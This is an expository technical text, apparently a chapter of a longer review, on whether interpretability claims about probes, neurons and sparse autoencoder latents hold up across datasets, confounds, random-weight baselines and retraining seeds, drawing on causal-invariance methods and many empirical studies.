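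These figures are optimistic because researchers seldom choose contexts at random. They tend to use existing datasets or reword their existing prompts. If the rewording never changes the punctuation, *r* is zero for that family of contexts, and any number of them will produce what Wimsatt called illusory robustness. It is much more efficient to guess what *k* might be and build a context that breaks the link. For example, someone testing a lie detector on models that lie only when told to needs a case in which a model lies without following instructions or follows instructions without lying.

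### Invariant causal prediction

Statisticians have worked out how differences between contexts, which they call environments, can reveal causes. The way a quantity depends on its full set of direct causes stays the same when something disturbs the other variables. The method in *Causal inference using invariant prediction* (Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen, 2015) searches for sets of variables with this property.

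The method needs a target, a list of candidate causes and data from several environments. In the example, the target is the probe's output and the candidates are *c* and *k*. For every subset of the candidates, including the empty one, the researcher predicts the target from that subset and tests whether the relation and the distribution of the errors around it are the same in all environments. If they are not, she rejects the subset. The method returns the candidates that appear in every subset she did not reject.

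The table applies this to the probe that reads only *k*, assuming enough data for the tests to detect any difference. In the twenty original contexts, half the texts are positive.

| Subset | Twenty contexts with *q* = 0.95 | Plus one with *q* = 0.05, half positive | Plus one with *q* = 0.05, 70% positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | Survives | Survives | Rejected |
| *c* | Survives | Rejected | Rejected |
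| *k* | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| *c* and *k* | Survives | Survives | Survives |
| **Answer** | Nothing | Nothing | *k* |

Every relation is the same across the original contexts. With those contexts alone, even the empty subset survives, because the probe outputs 1 on half the texts in each, so no candidate belongs to all the surviving subsets. Adding the reversed context eliminates *c* as a sufficient explanation, because the probability that the probe outputs 1 on a positive text falls from 0.95 to 0.05. But if half the texts in the reversed context are positive, the probe still outputs 1 on half of all its texts, and the empty subset survives again. Making 70% of the texts positive lowers the share of 1s to 0.32 (0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.95), which eliminates the empty subset and leaves *k* as the answer.

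This caution makes the method's guarantee possible. If each test rejects a true hypothesis with probability at most *α*, then the answer contains only true causes with probability at least 1 − *α*. This is because the set of true causes is one of the subsets tested, and it survives with probability at least 1 − *α*. When it survives, every variable in the answer must belong to it, since the answer contains only the variables that all surviving subsets share.

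The guarantee holds no matter how few or how similar the environments are. If they vary too little, the method returns nothing, as it does with a single environment. Twenty contexts with the same *q* and the same mix of texts count as one environment. Two environments can be enough to identify all the direct causes. In the linear models that Peters and colleagues analyse, this happens when the second environment changes the random variation in every variable except the target. A separate intervention on each variable also works.

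Their gene-knockout data include a simple real case. The activity of one yeast gene, YMR321C, varied clearly more in the experiments with knockouts than in those without, although the knockouts were of other genes, so the method rejected the empty subset. Given the activity of a second gene, YPL273W, the difference was no longer significant, so the subset containing only that gene survived. The method would return YPL273W unless another surviving subset left it out.

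The main version of the method makes two assumptions that matter for probes. The environments must not change how the target depends on its causes, and no unmeasured variable may influence both the target and its causes. If nobody has recorded *k*, the second assumption fails and *c* is the only candidate. The method then returns nothing from the twenty ordinary contexts. Adding the context from the last column would eliminate both *c* and the empty subset. With no subset left, the researcher would know that something was missing or that another assumption had failed, but not what. Peters and colleagues extend the method to some cases with hidden variables, but the extension takes much more computation.

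### Invariant risk minimisation

Testing every subset is impossible with raw activations, because the 896 numbers in an activation of Qwen2.5-0.5B have about 5 × 10²⁶⁹ subsets. There is also no reason to expect sentiment to occupy only a few particular numbers. In *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019), Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues proposed learning the relevant features instead of choosing among given ones.

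Their example is a classifier for pictures of cows and camels. Most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so a network can do well by using the background, but it then fails on a cow on a beach. Suppose that cows stand in pastures 80% of the time in one country and 90% in another, that camels stand in deserts at the same rates, and that both animals are equally common. A green background then means a cow with probability 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. No single rule for turning backgrounds into probabilities is best in both countries, but a rule based on the animal's shape could be.

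This is the idea behind the method. It looks for a representation, meaning a set of features computed from the input, such that one classifier on top of these features is the best possible in every environment at once. Among the representations that satisfy this constraint, it chooses the one with the lowest total error. Because the constraint is hard to enforce exactly, Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty and minimised

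Σₑ [*R*ₑ(*Φ*) + *λ* ‖∇_*w* *R*ₑ(*w* · *Φ*)‖²], with the gradient taken at *w* = 1.

Here *Φ* is the whole predictor, *R*ₑ is its error in environment *e*, and *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. The second term measures how much a slight rescaling of the predictor's output would change the error in that environment. It is zero when no small rescaling would reduce that error.

In a numerical example from the same paper, a variable *X*₁ causes *Y*, which in turn causes *X*₂. *X*₁ and the noise in *Y* each have a variance of 10 in one environment and 20 in the other, while *X*₂ is *Y* plus noise with a variance of 1. A regression of *Y* on *X*₁ alone has a coefficient of 1 in both environments, but the weights in a regression on both variables change, from 0.09 for *X*₁ and 0.91 for *X*₂ in the first environment to 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Ordinary training on the combined data would favour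 *X*₂ because it predicts *Y* more accurately, but those predictions would fail wherever something other than *Y* determined *X*₂.

The method depends on the confound varying across contexts. If cows stood in pastures 80% of the time in both countries, the background would satisfy the constraint just as well as the animal's shape. Similarly, exclamation marks would satisfy it in all twenty original contexts.

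### How many environments it takes

Even confounds that vary can combine into something stable. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analysed data with invariant features, whose relation to the label is the same in every environment, and environmental features, whose relation to the label changes. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, so small samples could not explain any failure. When the observations are a linear function of the features, the best solution under invariant risk minimization uses only the invariant features if and only if there are more environments than dimensions of environmental features.

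Let *u* and *v* be two environmental features, each with random variation of variance 1. In context A, *u* averages 2 for positive texts and −2 for negative ones, and *v* is noise. In context B, *u* and *v* swap roles. Neither feature predicts sentiment in both contexts, but (*u* + *v*)/√2 averages √2 for positive texts and −√2 for negative ones in both. A probe that reads this sum is right 92% of the time in A and in B. In a third context, where *u* and *v* both average −1 for positive texts and 1 for negative ones, the probe is right 8% of the time.

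Training can therefore assemble a shared confound from features that each work in only some of the contexts, so the confound needn't be one recognisable thing like an exclamation mark. If the environmental features had 100 dimensions, the theorem would require at least 101 environments, and Rosenfeld and colleagues think real problems are unlikely to meet this condition. With fewer environments, a predictor that uses some environmental features has a lower error on the training data than one that ignores them all, so the method favours the wrong solution.

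Their result for non-linear data is worse. They construct a predictor that agrees with the correct one on almost all the training data but behaves like an ordinary, confounded predictor in environments different enough from its training environments. If the confound is reversed there, its accuracy can fall almost to zero. This proves that such a predictor exists and nearly satisfies the method's requirements, but it doesn't prove that training will always find it.

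Adding environments also can't fix a faulty test of invariance. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) gives an example with two binary inputs in which two environments are enough to determine which predictors are invariant. A variant of invariant risk minimization still fails in this example because its criterion differs from the definition of invariance it is meant to implement.

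### Sentences with a controlled confound

Worst-case theorems don't establish how often probes go wrong in practice. In December 2025, Mueller, Lee and colleagues reported an experiment in *From Isolation to Entanglement* in which they controlled the confound. They used a grammar to generate 382,459 training sentences, each with a known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They then changed the mix of sentences to make positive sentiment and scientific subject matter increasingly correlated. The 1,007 test sentences had no such correlation, so they served as the context that breaks the link.

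They compared probes with several kinds of SAE on activations from two language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B. For each concept, they took the output of the probe, or of the SAE latent that followed the concept most closely, and scored it by how well it correlated with the true label. The probes' scores held steady until the correlation in the training data reached 0.5 and then declined, though probes remained the best method up to 0.9. One kind of SAE, trained on the differences between pairs of activations, kept its score even at a training correlation of 1, but scored lower than the probes for most of the range.

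For two evenly split binary variables, the correlation is 2*q* − 1, so 0.5 corresponds to *q* = 0.75 and 0.9 to *q* = 0.95. The conversion is only rough for these sentences, which were not evenly split, but it puts the exclamation marks well inside the range where the probes had begun to deteriorate. Mueller and colleagues, however, conclude that with the best architecture a confound may not matter unless the correlation is nearly complete. That is plausible for their sentences, which express four simple concepts in a narrow range of patterns and include many exceptions from which a probe can learn. Natural text has far more features that could serve as *k*, and nobody controls how often they co-occur with the concept.

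The same experiment also tested whether steering a latent that tracks one concept changes only that concept. Mueller and colleagues steered the best latent for each value of a concept, such as past tense, and measured the effect on all the values with probes on the model's last layer. Their selectivity score divides the intended effect by the sum of the effects on the other concepts. Average scores ranged from 0.25 to 0.84 across three kinds of SAE, both models and two levels of correlation. At 0.25, the side effects added up to four times the intended effect, although they were spread over seven to nine other values.

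Selectivity did not consistently fall as the correlation in the training data rose. For one kind of SAE, it fell from 0.84 to 0.53 in Pythia but rose from 0.45 to 0.67 in Gemma. The correlation the experimenters introduced therefore does not fully explain the side effects. Even when a latent passes a test with the confound removed, intervening on it can also change other concepts.

### Image probes that never saw the concept

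Confounds did much more damage in an experiment with natural images. In *Probing the Probes*, Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025) trained linear probes on ResNet50, a widely used image classifier, for 148 kinds of object, such as horses, cars and buildings. Each probe's training set had 50 images with the object and 50 without. The direction a probe learns is called a concept activation vector.

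They then trained a second probe only on images without the object. For horses, they collected 50 horse-free images that the first probe had wrongly classified as containing horses, and trained the second probe to distinguish these from ordinary images without horses. On new images, half of them with the object, the second probes still averaged 74% accuracy, compared with 81% for the first probes and 50% for chance. The two directions for the same object had an average cosine similarity of 0.62. For comparison, the directions for a sink and a toilet, which are different objects found in similar places, had a similarity of 0.44.

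Some of the false positives may have resembled the object itself, as a donkey resembles a horse, so the surroundings may not explain all of the 74%. But Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also tested the effect of the surroundings directly by replacing the backgrounds of the test images with random ones, which is like setting *q* to 0.5 for everything in the background. The standard probes' accuracy fell from 82.9% to 55.1%.

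Part of that drop probably occurred because the altered images were harder. Some of the objects filled as little as 1% of the picture, and ResNet50 had not been trained on such composites. Even probes trained with outlines marking where the objects were reached only 60.7% at best on the same test. Those probes had scored 72.8% on the normal images, well below the standard probes, so selecting a probe by its accuracy on normal images would have favored one that depended more on the background.

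The small training sets help explain why these probes did worse than those trained on generated sentences. An activation in this layer has about 100,000 numbers, so with only a hundred images, a huge number of directions separate the two classes perfectly. Many of them can rely on grass or sky instead of the horse. More training images improved the standard probes but barely improved the accuracy of the simpler method, which subtracts average activations.

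Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues also measured invariance. They flipped the images, removed the colour or added noise, and calculated how much of the resulting change in the activations lay along the probe's direction. A score of 1 means that none of the change lay along that direction. The standard probes scored 0.989 for flipping, 0.982 for removing colour and 0.978 for noise. Flipping a picture of a horse in a field leaves the field in place, so a probe that detects grass can pass this test as easily as one that detects horses.

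Replacing the background cut accuracy almost to chance, but the score was still 0.938. Almost any direction would score high in a space this large, because nearly all pairs of directions are almost perpendicular. A random direction in *d* dimensions has an expected score of about 1 − √(2/(π*d*)). With 100,000 dimensions that is more than 0.997, so a direction that represented nothing would look more stable than any of the standard probes.

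## Neurons in BERT that seem to mean different things in different texts

Replacing the backgrounds of images showed which probes had relied on grass instead of horses. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues at Google (2021) reported an early result of this kind for language models in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. They found that a neuron's apparent meaning changed when they changed the collection of texts. They represented each sentence by the last-layer activation of BERT, a 2018 language model, at a marker token that opens every input. This activation has 768 numbers, and they called each number a neuron.

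### Naming a neuron from its top sentences

To label a neuron, a researcher runs a collection of sentences through the model, sorts them by the neuron's activation and looks for something the top ten have in common. The same procedure works for any direction in activation space if the researcher sorts by the dot product of the activation vector with that direction.

Among 164,246 questions from Quora, the ones that activated neuron 221 most strongly asked what various songs mean. Among 58,645 Wikipedia sentences from a question-answering dataset, the top ones began with dates and reported events, such as an RAF pilot ramming a German bomber in 1940. Among 198,085 sentences from online novels, the top ones described characters pulling things out of pockets and briefcases. Bolukbasi and colleagues also used a fourth collection, 203,736 other Wikipedia sentences.

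They then had annotators look for patterns in sets of ten sentences. Two annotators judged each set. They knew which collection it came from, but not whether its sentences were top-activating or randomly drawn.

| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets judged | Both annotators saw a pattern | Annotators disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest for a neuron | 25 | 80% | 8% |
| Highest for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% |
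| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% |

Within a collection, the patterns were fairly strong. When annotators found a pattern in a set of ten sentences, about seven fitted it if the set came from a neuron or a random direction, compared with five if the sentences were random. But across the four collections, annotators found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

The samples are small, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, points out that the paper gives no confidence intervals. With 20 successes out of 25, the true rate for neurons could plausibly be anywhere from 61% to 91%. That range is too wide to show a difference between neurons and random directions, but both clearly have higher rates than random sentences. A random direction mixes all 768 neurons in arbitrary proportions, and nobody expects it to represent a concept. A convincing pattern in the top ten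 sentences is therefore poor evidence that a neuron is a meaningful unit, even within a single dataset.

### Why the patterns appear

Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. The first is that each collection covers only a narrow slice of possible English sentences. A linear classifier could usually identify a sentence's collection from BERT's activation, so the collections occupy largely separate regions of the activation space.

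The second is that BERT places similar sentences close together. Suppose that, in two dimensions, Quora's questions about songs lie near (3, 5), Wikipedia's dated events lie near (3, −5), and all the other sentences have a smaller first coordinate. Sorting by the first coordinate then puts songs at the top of the Quora list and dates at the top of the Wikipedia list, although that coordinate needn't represent either songs or dates.

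This led Bolukbasi and colleagues to distinguish three ways a model might arrange a concept. A global concept becomes more common along some direction from any starting point. A dataset-level concept does so only within one dataset's region. A local concept is a cluster, with no direction along which it increases.

They looked for the first two by counting words. For each neuron, they divided the sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily from group to group, which would happen by chance 1.7% of the time. In any single collection, it happened for 23 to 30% of neuron-word pairs. Only about 1.6% of pairs showed a steady rise in all four collections or a steady fall in all four. Multiplying the collections' separate rates gives about 0.06%, the share expected if the collections were unrelated, so BERT seems to have some global directions.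 But most of the regularities in any one collection were not global, and the most consistent trends were for the quotation mark and very common words such as "can" and "is".

The third explanation is human error. One annotator reported 1.6 patterns per direction and another reported 0.56. Human error can't explain the whole illusion, because the same people rarely agreed on a pattern in random sentences. A few strange sentences weren't responsible either. The 1% of Quora questions farthest from the rest accounted for 48% of that collection's top activations, but the illusion persisted when Bolukbasi and colleagues removed the farthest 10%.

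Another problem is that the labelling procedure ignores every sentence outside the top ten. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) gives the example of a neuron that is active only on pets. The animals in the test images are two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Every image that activates the neuron shows an animal, so "animal" looks as good a label as "pet" until you check the inactive images and find the bear, the monkey and the flamingo. A similar check on neuron 221 would look for Quora questions about songs that leave it inactive. That would catch a label that is too broad for Quora, but a label that passes there could still fail on Wikipedia, so a second collection of texts is still needed.

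### What the failure refutes

The result refutes the claim that neuron 221 represents questions about songs wherever it is active. It is consistent with the narrower claim that, among these Quora questions, the neuron activates most strongly on questions about songs. Someone could still use the neuron to search Quora for such questions.

It also doesn't settle whether neuron 221 has a single role that produces all three patterns but is too complicated for a short label. And it doesn't show whether BERT uses the neuron, which *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* notes is a separate causal question.

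### Sparse autoencoder latents on new data

Researchers adopted SAEs partly because single neurons often respond to several unrelated things. But people usually name SAE latents, like neurons, from the texts that activate them most, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes that SAEs yield plausible-looking latents even on networks with random weights. In 2025, two studies tested whether latents chosen on one dataset carry over to others.

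Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?*, looked for latents that indicate whether Gemma 2 has enough information to answer a question. They chose the latents using 2,000 examples from SQuAD, a set of passages with answerable and unanswerable questions. They then compared these latents with linear probes trained on the model's activations. On new SQuAD questions, the best single latents were right about 80% of the time and the probes about 90%.

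They then tried four other datasets. Two contained questions about passages, one contained equations in which a variable might have no value, and one asked the age of either a famous actor or a person with an invented name. Several latents and the probe did well on the equations. Some latents matched the probe on one passage dataset but did badly on the other, which consists of yes-or-no questions. The probe did badly on the actors, and a few latents did better. The probe's results on new datasets also varied widely with the sample of SQuAD questions used to train it, so neither method was dependable.

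Rewording the SQuAD prompt in five ways made little difference to either method. A researcher who varied only the wording would have found the latents and probes robust but learned almost nothing about how they behave on equations or actors.

When Heindrich and colleagues searched each dataset separately, they found a latent for each with over 80% accuracy. They conclude that good latents exist but the usual search misses them. This is encouraging only if those latents represent answerability. On the actor dataset, a latent for famous names would do well without representing answerability, and the researchers suspect that the model has special features for celebrities.

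In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) ran a broader comparison on 113 classification datasets, mainly with Gemma-2-9B. For each dataset, they picked the method that scored best on validation data and measured its score on test data. They did this first with only ordinary classifiers to choose from, then with SAE-based probes added. SAE probes scored best on validation data for 14 datasets, but adding them slightly lowered the average test score. On eight datasets whose test texts differed systematically from the training texts, for example in language, SAE probes often did worse than logistic regression.

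One of the eight tasks was to detect the phrase "living room". A single latent had an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences and 0.64 on French translations. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French. As with neuron 221, the failure refutes the broad label "living rooms in any language" but not the narrower label "the English phrase 'living room'".

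Another latent separated human from machine-written text with an AUROC of 0.82, but it responded mainly to punctuation. The machine-written texts in that dataset more often ended in a full stop, and the human ones in a space. This is a real example of the exclamation-mark problem, and testing on more datasets with the same difference would not have exposed it. Logistic regression on the ordinary activations picked up the same difference, so the problem came from the data, not the SAE.

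*Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), however, reports that classifiers built on SAE latents did better on shifted image data than classifiers built on the original activations. The paper suggests that training the SAEs on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, may have made the classes easier to learn. The improvement would then come more from extra data than from finding the right concepts. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) shows that ordinary probes can also fail on new combinations of concepts when a model represents more concepts than its activations have dimensions, even if each concept appeared in their training data.

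### Neurons that predict hallucinations

A probe can also transfer well when the claim about its individual neurons does not hold. In *H-Neurons*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked in the MLP blocks of six language models for neurons that predict hallucinations (false but plausible answers). For each model, they trained a sparse probe on answers to general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA, and it kept fewer than one neuron in a thousand. They tested each probe on web questions, biomedical questions and questions about invented things. In 17 of the 18 tests, the probe beat one built on the same number of random neurons, usually by more than ten percentage points. Scaling up the neurons' activations also made the models more likely to accept false premises and misleading context. Gao and colleagues concluded that the neurons capture general patterns of hallucination.

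The method has a known weakness when neurons are correlated. A sparse probe is trained with a penalty proportional to the sum of the absolute values of its weights, which drives most weights to zero. Suppose two neurons always have the same activation and the best prediction needs a total weight of 1. Weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.5, 0.5) give identical predictions and identical penalties, so we can't tell from the data which neuron matters. If the activations are almost identical, small chance differences in the sample determine which neuron the probe picks. A penalty on squared weights would be 1 for the first two choices and 0.5 for the third, so it spreads the weight over both neurons.

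In *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (September 2026), Cavus, Sabu and colleagues checked for this problem in Gemma 3 4B, which has 348,160 such neurons. They sampled ten answers to each question and kept only the questions that the model got right every time or wrong every time. Separate probes for trivia, biomedical and web questions selected 22 neurons in total, and 19 of these had a correlation above 0.7 with at least one unselected neuron. The paper doesn't report how often ordinary neurons are this correlated, so the count alone is weak evidence, but other tests also suggested the problem was present. Refitting the probes on resampled data selected sets of neurons that only partly overlapped. With a penalty on squared weights, between none and a quarter of the originally selected neurons ranked among the top ones, depending on the dataset.

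The trivia and biomedical probes shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance. The trivia and web probes shared one, and the biomedical and web probes shared none. Yet each probe performed above chance when Cavus and colleagues tested it on the other two datasets, with AUROCs from 0.63 to 0.87. Information about hallucination is therefore present across these datasets, but many different sets of neurons can encode it.

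The causal evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Switching off nine selected neurons lowered accuracy on trivia from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons from the same layers lowered it to 48.2%. The drop is also puzzling, because removing a cause of hallucination should not make answers worse. One possible reason is that the nine included neurons that predict correct answers as well as neurons that predict false ones. Cavus and colleagues did not test whether switching off the neurons damaged the model's general abilities.

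Two other studies from 2026 also found that different sets of neurons or SAE latents can capture much of the same information. In *NeuroActiSep* (2026), selecting neurons helped most when the probe could use only a few, while random sets of a few hundred recovered much of the same signal. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai et al., 2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data with a reference SAE trained on 500 million tokens. An SAE for Gemma-2-2B trained on 5 million tokens reconstructed activations nearly as well as the reference, but only 2% of its latents closely matched the reference's. With 50 million tokens, 29% did.

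### One failure against many successes

As with the exclamation marks, another English dataset could not show whether the "living room" latent responds to living rooms in any language or only to the English phrase, because both hypotheses predict success in English. A test in French could show this, and a success might have distinguished the two hypotheses just as well as the failure did.

A failure is usually stronger evidence than a success, because researchers seldom know all the rival hypotheses. A failure counts against a general claim whatever the true explanation is. For example, researchers could use the Wikipedia sentences to reject the label "songs" for neuron 221 without knowing what the neuron does respond to. When a claim holds in a new context, that counts only against rivals that predicted it would fail there, and the correct explanation may be a rival that also predicted success.

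A failure in a new context counts against a claim only if the claim covers that context and the test measures what is claimed. When Cavus and colleagues applied the biomedical probe to trivia, its balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on correct and on false answers) was 0.502, barely above the 0.5 expected by chance. Its AUROC was 0.63, so it still ranked the answers somewhat better than chance, but its cut-off for calling an answer false no longer worked. This failure is evidence against using the probe unchanged, but not against a shared signal.

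Gao and colleagues' 17 successes are good evidence that hallucinations are predictable across kinds of question, but they give little reason to single out the selected neurons, because correlated neurons could have produced the same results. In the eighteenth test, which asked Llama-3.1-8B about invented things, a probe using the selected neurons was right 43.1% of the time and one using random neurons 50.6%, so the probe does not detect every kind of hallucination in every model.

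## Feature scores that stay high when the network is random

The comparisons so far varied the texts, the language or the choice of neurons, but nearly all used a trained network. A null model with random weights tests whether a result depends on training. If it doesn't, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, as with the twenty contexts in the exclamation-mark example, and the result doesn't show anything about what the network learned.

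Julius Adebayo and colleagues made this test well known in 2018 with *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. The researchers replaced the classifier's trained weights with random ones, starting from the output layer, and recalculated the maps. Some kinds of map changed, but those from Guided Backpropagation still clearly outlined the object after the upper layers were randomized. The outline came largely from edges in the picture, so people who judged the maps by eye could credit the classifier with something it had not learned.

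### Sparse autoencoders on untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied the same idea to SAEs in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained separate SAEs on five versions of each Pythia language model they studied, from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. The versions differ in their weights and in their embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens at the model's input.

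| Version | Weights | Embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | Trained | Trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | Random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix | Trained |
| Re-randomised throughout | Random in the same way | Random in the same way |
| Step 0 | As they were before training | As they were before training |
| Noise control | Trained | New random numbers each time a token occurs |

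Heap and colleagues then calculated auto-interpretability scores for 100 latents from each SAE. These scores measure how well a short description predicts when a latent is active. A language model (Llama 3.1 70B) reads texts that activate the latent and writes a description, such as "words for pets". It then gets new texts with certain tokens marked. The marked tokens activated the latent in only some of these texts. Using only the description, the model predicts which markings are correct, and the score is the AUROC of its predictions.

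In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. In the smallest model, the randomised versions scored noticeably lower than the trained one. This fits Bricken and colleagues' (2023) finding that such scores separated trained single-layer networks from random ones. On measures of how well the SAE reconstructs the activations, the randomised versions were also generally closer to the trained model than to the noise control.

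All this evidence comes from one family of models and ordinary text. In 2024, Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess-playing transformers than from random ones. Heap and colleagues suggest that language is different because rare concepts often correspond to rare words, while a useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, doesn't have to be rare.

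### What a random network preserves

A random network still receives real text. As long as each token has a fixed embedding, even a random one, the layers transform "lion" consistently, and an SAE can learn a latent that responds to "lion" and little else. The description "the word lion" is then correct and scores well. The noise control removes this consistency, which is why its scores are so low.

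The same argument applies to more general features of the input. Suppose a long list *z*, mostly zeros, records which features are present, and a matrix *D* compresses it into a shorter activation *x* = *Dz*. Multiplying by a random weight matrix *W* gives *Wx* = (*WD*)*z*. The result still combines the same few features, but along new directions, so an SAE may be able to recover them.

The "lion" latent does respond to that word, so one could argue that the SAE describes the random network correctly. An earlier version of the paper was even titled *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*. But even if the description is correct, a high score doesn't show that the network learned anything, and people usually cite these scores as evidence of learned features.

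The reply may also fail to cover every case. In toy experiments, Heap and colleagues passed data through small random networks and measured how well SAEs could reconstruct the outputs with few active latents. The outputs looked almost as sparse when the inputs were noise as when they contained real features. Random layers may therefore create some of the apparent structure, in which case the SAE latents would not correspond to anything in the text. The experiments don't establish which explanation matters more in full-sized transformers.

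Heap and colleagues did find that entropy distinguished trained networks from randomised ones. They used it to measure how each latent's activity was spread over different tokens. A latent that responds only to "lion" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that responds equally to eight different words has 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as expected if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In randomised networks, it tended to be lower and did not rise in this way.

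A latent that responds to many different words and has an accurate short description is better evidence of learning than a latent with only one of these properties. High entropy alone isn't enough, because the noise control's latents also had it, and they responded to many tokens with no describable pattern.

### Sparse autoencoders with random parts

Randomising the network tests how much a score depends on the network's training, while *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, February 2026) tests how much it depends on the SAE's training. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each latent is, and a decoder, which gives each latent a direction to add to the reconstruction. The researchers kept the language model intact and built three baselines. In the first, the decoder directions were random and fixed. In the second, the encoder's weights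 were random and fixed, but its activation thresholds could adapt. In the third, the "soft-frozen" baseline, the decoder directions started at random and could move, but each had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting direction.

On one layer of Gemma-2-2B, the soft-frozen baseline came close to ordinary SAEs. It explained 79% of the variance in the activations, compared with 85%, and its mean auto-interpretability score was 0.88, compared with 0.90. It also did as well on a test of causal editing, scoring 0.73 compared with 0.72. In this test, researchers swap latent values to make the model place Paris in Japan, for example, without changing its answer that Parisians speak French.

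The two fully frozen baselines did clearly worse on some of these tests, explaining only 58 and 60% of the variance and scoring roughly 0.57 to 0.63 on causal editing. They did better at detecting a concept, such as sentiment or the language of a text, from the single best latent. The frozen decoder matched the ordinary SAE's accuracy of 0.70, and the frozen encoder reached 0.65. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with 73,728 latents to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The activations also come from a trained model, and Khan and colleagues found that even random directions in such a model carry some information about sentiment.

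The strongest comparison therefore depends on a baseline that is only partly random. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions. If the 73,728 starting directions were uniformly random, the one closest to any given feature would typically have a cosine of about 0.09 with it. Moving that direction as far as the limit allows could raise the cosine to about 0.67, which is substantial learning. The result shows that directions can score well without moving far from their random starting points, but it doesn't show that learning is unnecessary.

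A synthetic test in the same paper is more direct because the true features are known. Korznikov and colleagues generated 100-dimensional activations from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time and some much more common than others. Four kinds of SAE all explained about 71% of the variance, but one recovered 43% of the true features while the other three recovered only 7 to 9%, mainly the most common ones. Reconstruction quality therefore could not be used to tell which SAE had found more of the true features.

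Learned latents can still beat random ones by a wide margin. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) compared an SAE with a random dictionary of the same width on tasks that require finding corresponding items. The score was the average of 1 divided by the rank of the correct match, so a method that always ranked it second would score 0.5. On three biomedical tests, the SAE scored 0.10 to 0.13 higher than the random dictionary, which scored lower than the original activations. This result is more convincing because the rule for deciding whether the learned features mattered was fixed in advance.

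### Retraining from another seed

Even when an SAE outperforms a random one, its latents may depend on its random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs to maximize average similarity, and counted a latent as shared if its encoder and decoder vectors were both matched to the same counterpart with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared in an SAE with 131,000 latents trained on one MLP block of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% in a smaller SAE for Pythia 160M.

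Unshared latents often had good descriptions. One, with a description score of 0.865, responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, but its closest available match in the other SAE responded to characters embedded in longer words. Latents that recurred in more SAEs were easier to describe on average, but a good description doesn't guarantee that a latent would reappear if someone retrained the SAE.

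The 30% figure does not hold for all SAEs. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller SAEs, after longer training, and with an older design that penalises total activity instead of fixing the number of active latents. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, 2026) trained 96 SAEs with 16,384 latents each on GPT-2 and matched latents by their decoder directions alone. About 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% appeared in at most 5% of them.

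The unstable latents were less important for the model. Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable latents as stable ones, because the unstable ones were active less often, and removing them still did less damage to reconstruction and next-token prediction. Descriptions of unstable latents also mentioned word fragments much more often, such as "Tor" at the start of a word.

The unstable latents still had something in common across seeds. If several features lie in one plane, an SAE can describe points in that plane with many pairs of directions, and its initial weights may determine which pair it learns. Two SAEs could then span the same plane without sharing any individual direction. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced this with artificial data in which 80 features pointed in general directions and 20 lay in a plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost every time, but latents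 for the other 20 reappeared in only about a quarter of the runs.

In GPT-2, the unstable latents occupied an effective 59 to 65% of the available dimensions. Subspaces this large overlap considerably by chance, so overlap alone would be weak evidence that different SAEs share a subspace. Gerasimov and colleagues have better evidence, because smaller subspaces fitted to one SAE's unstable latents described another SAE's unstable latents almost as well as subspaces fitted to them directly. A claim about the subspace can therefore replicate even if a claim about one of its latents doesn't. But the SAEs were all trained on the same activations in the same order, so the result doesn't show that the subspace would recur with different text.

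In one comparison, stability across seeds distinguished a trained network from a random one better than auto-interpretability scores did. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable latents fell sharply, although the latents could still have high auto-interpretability scores.

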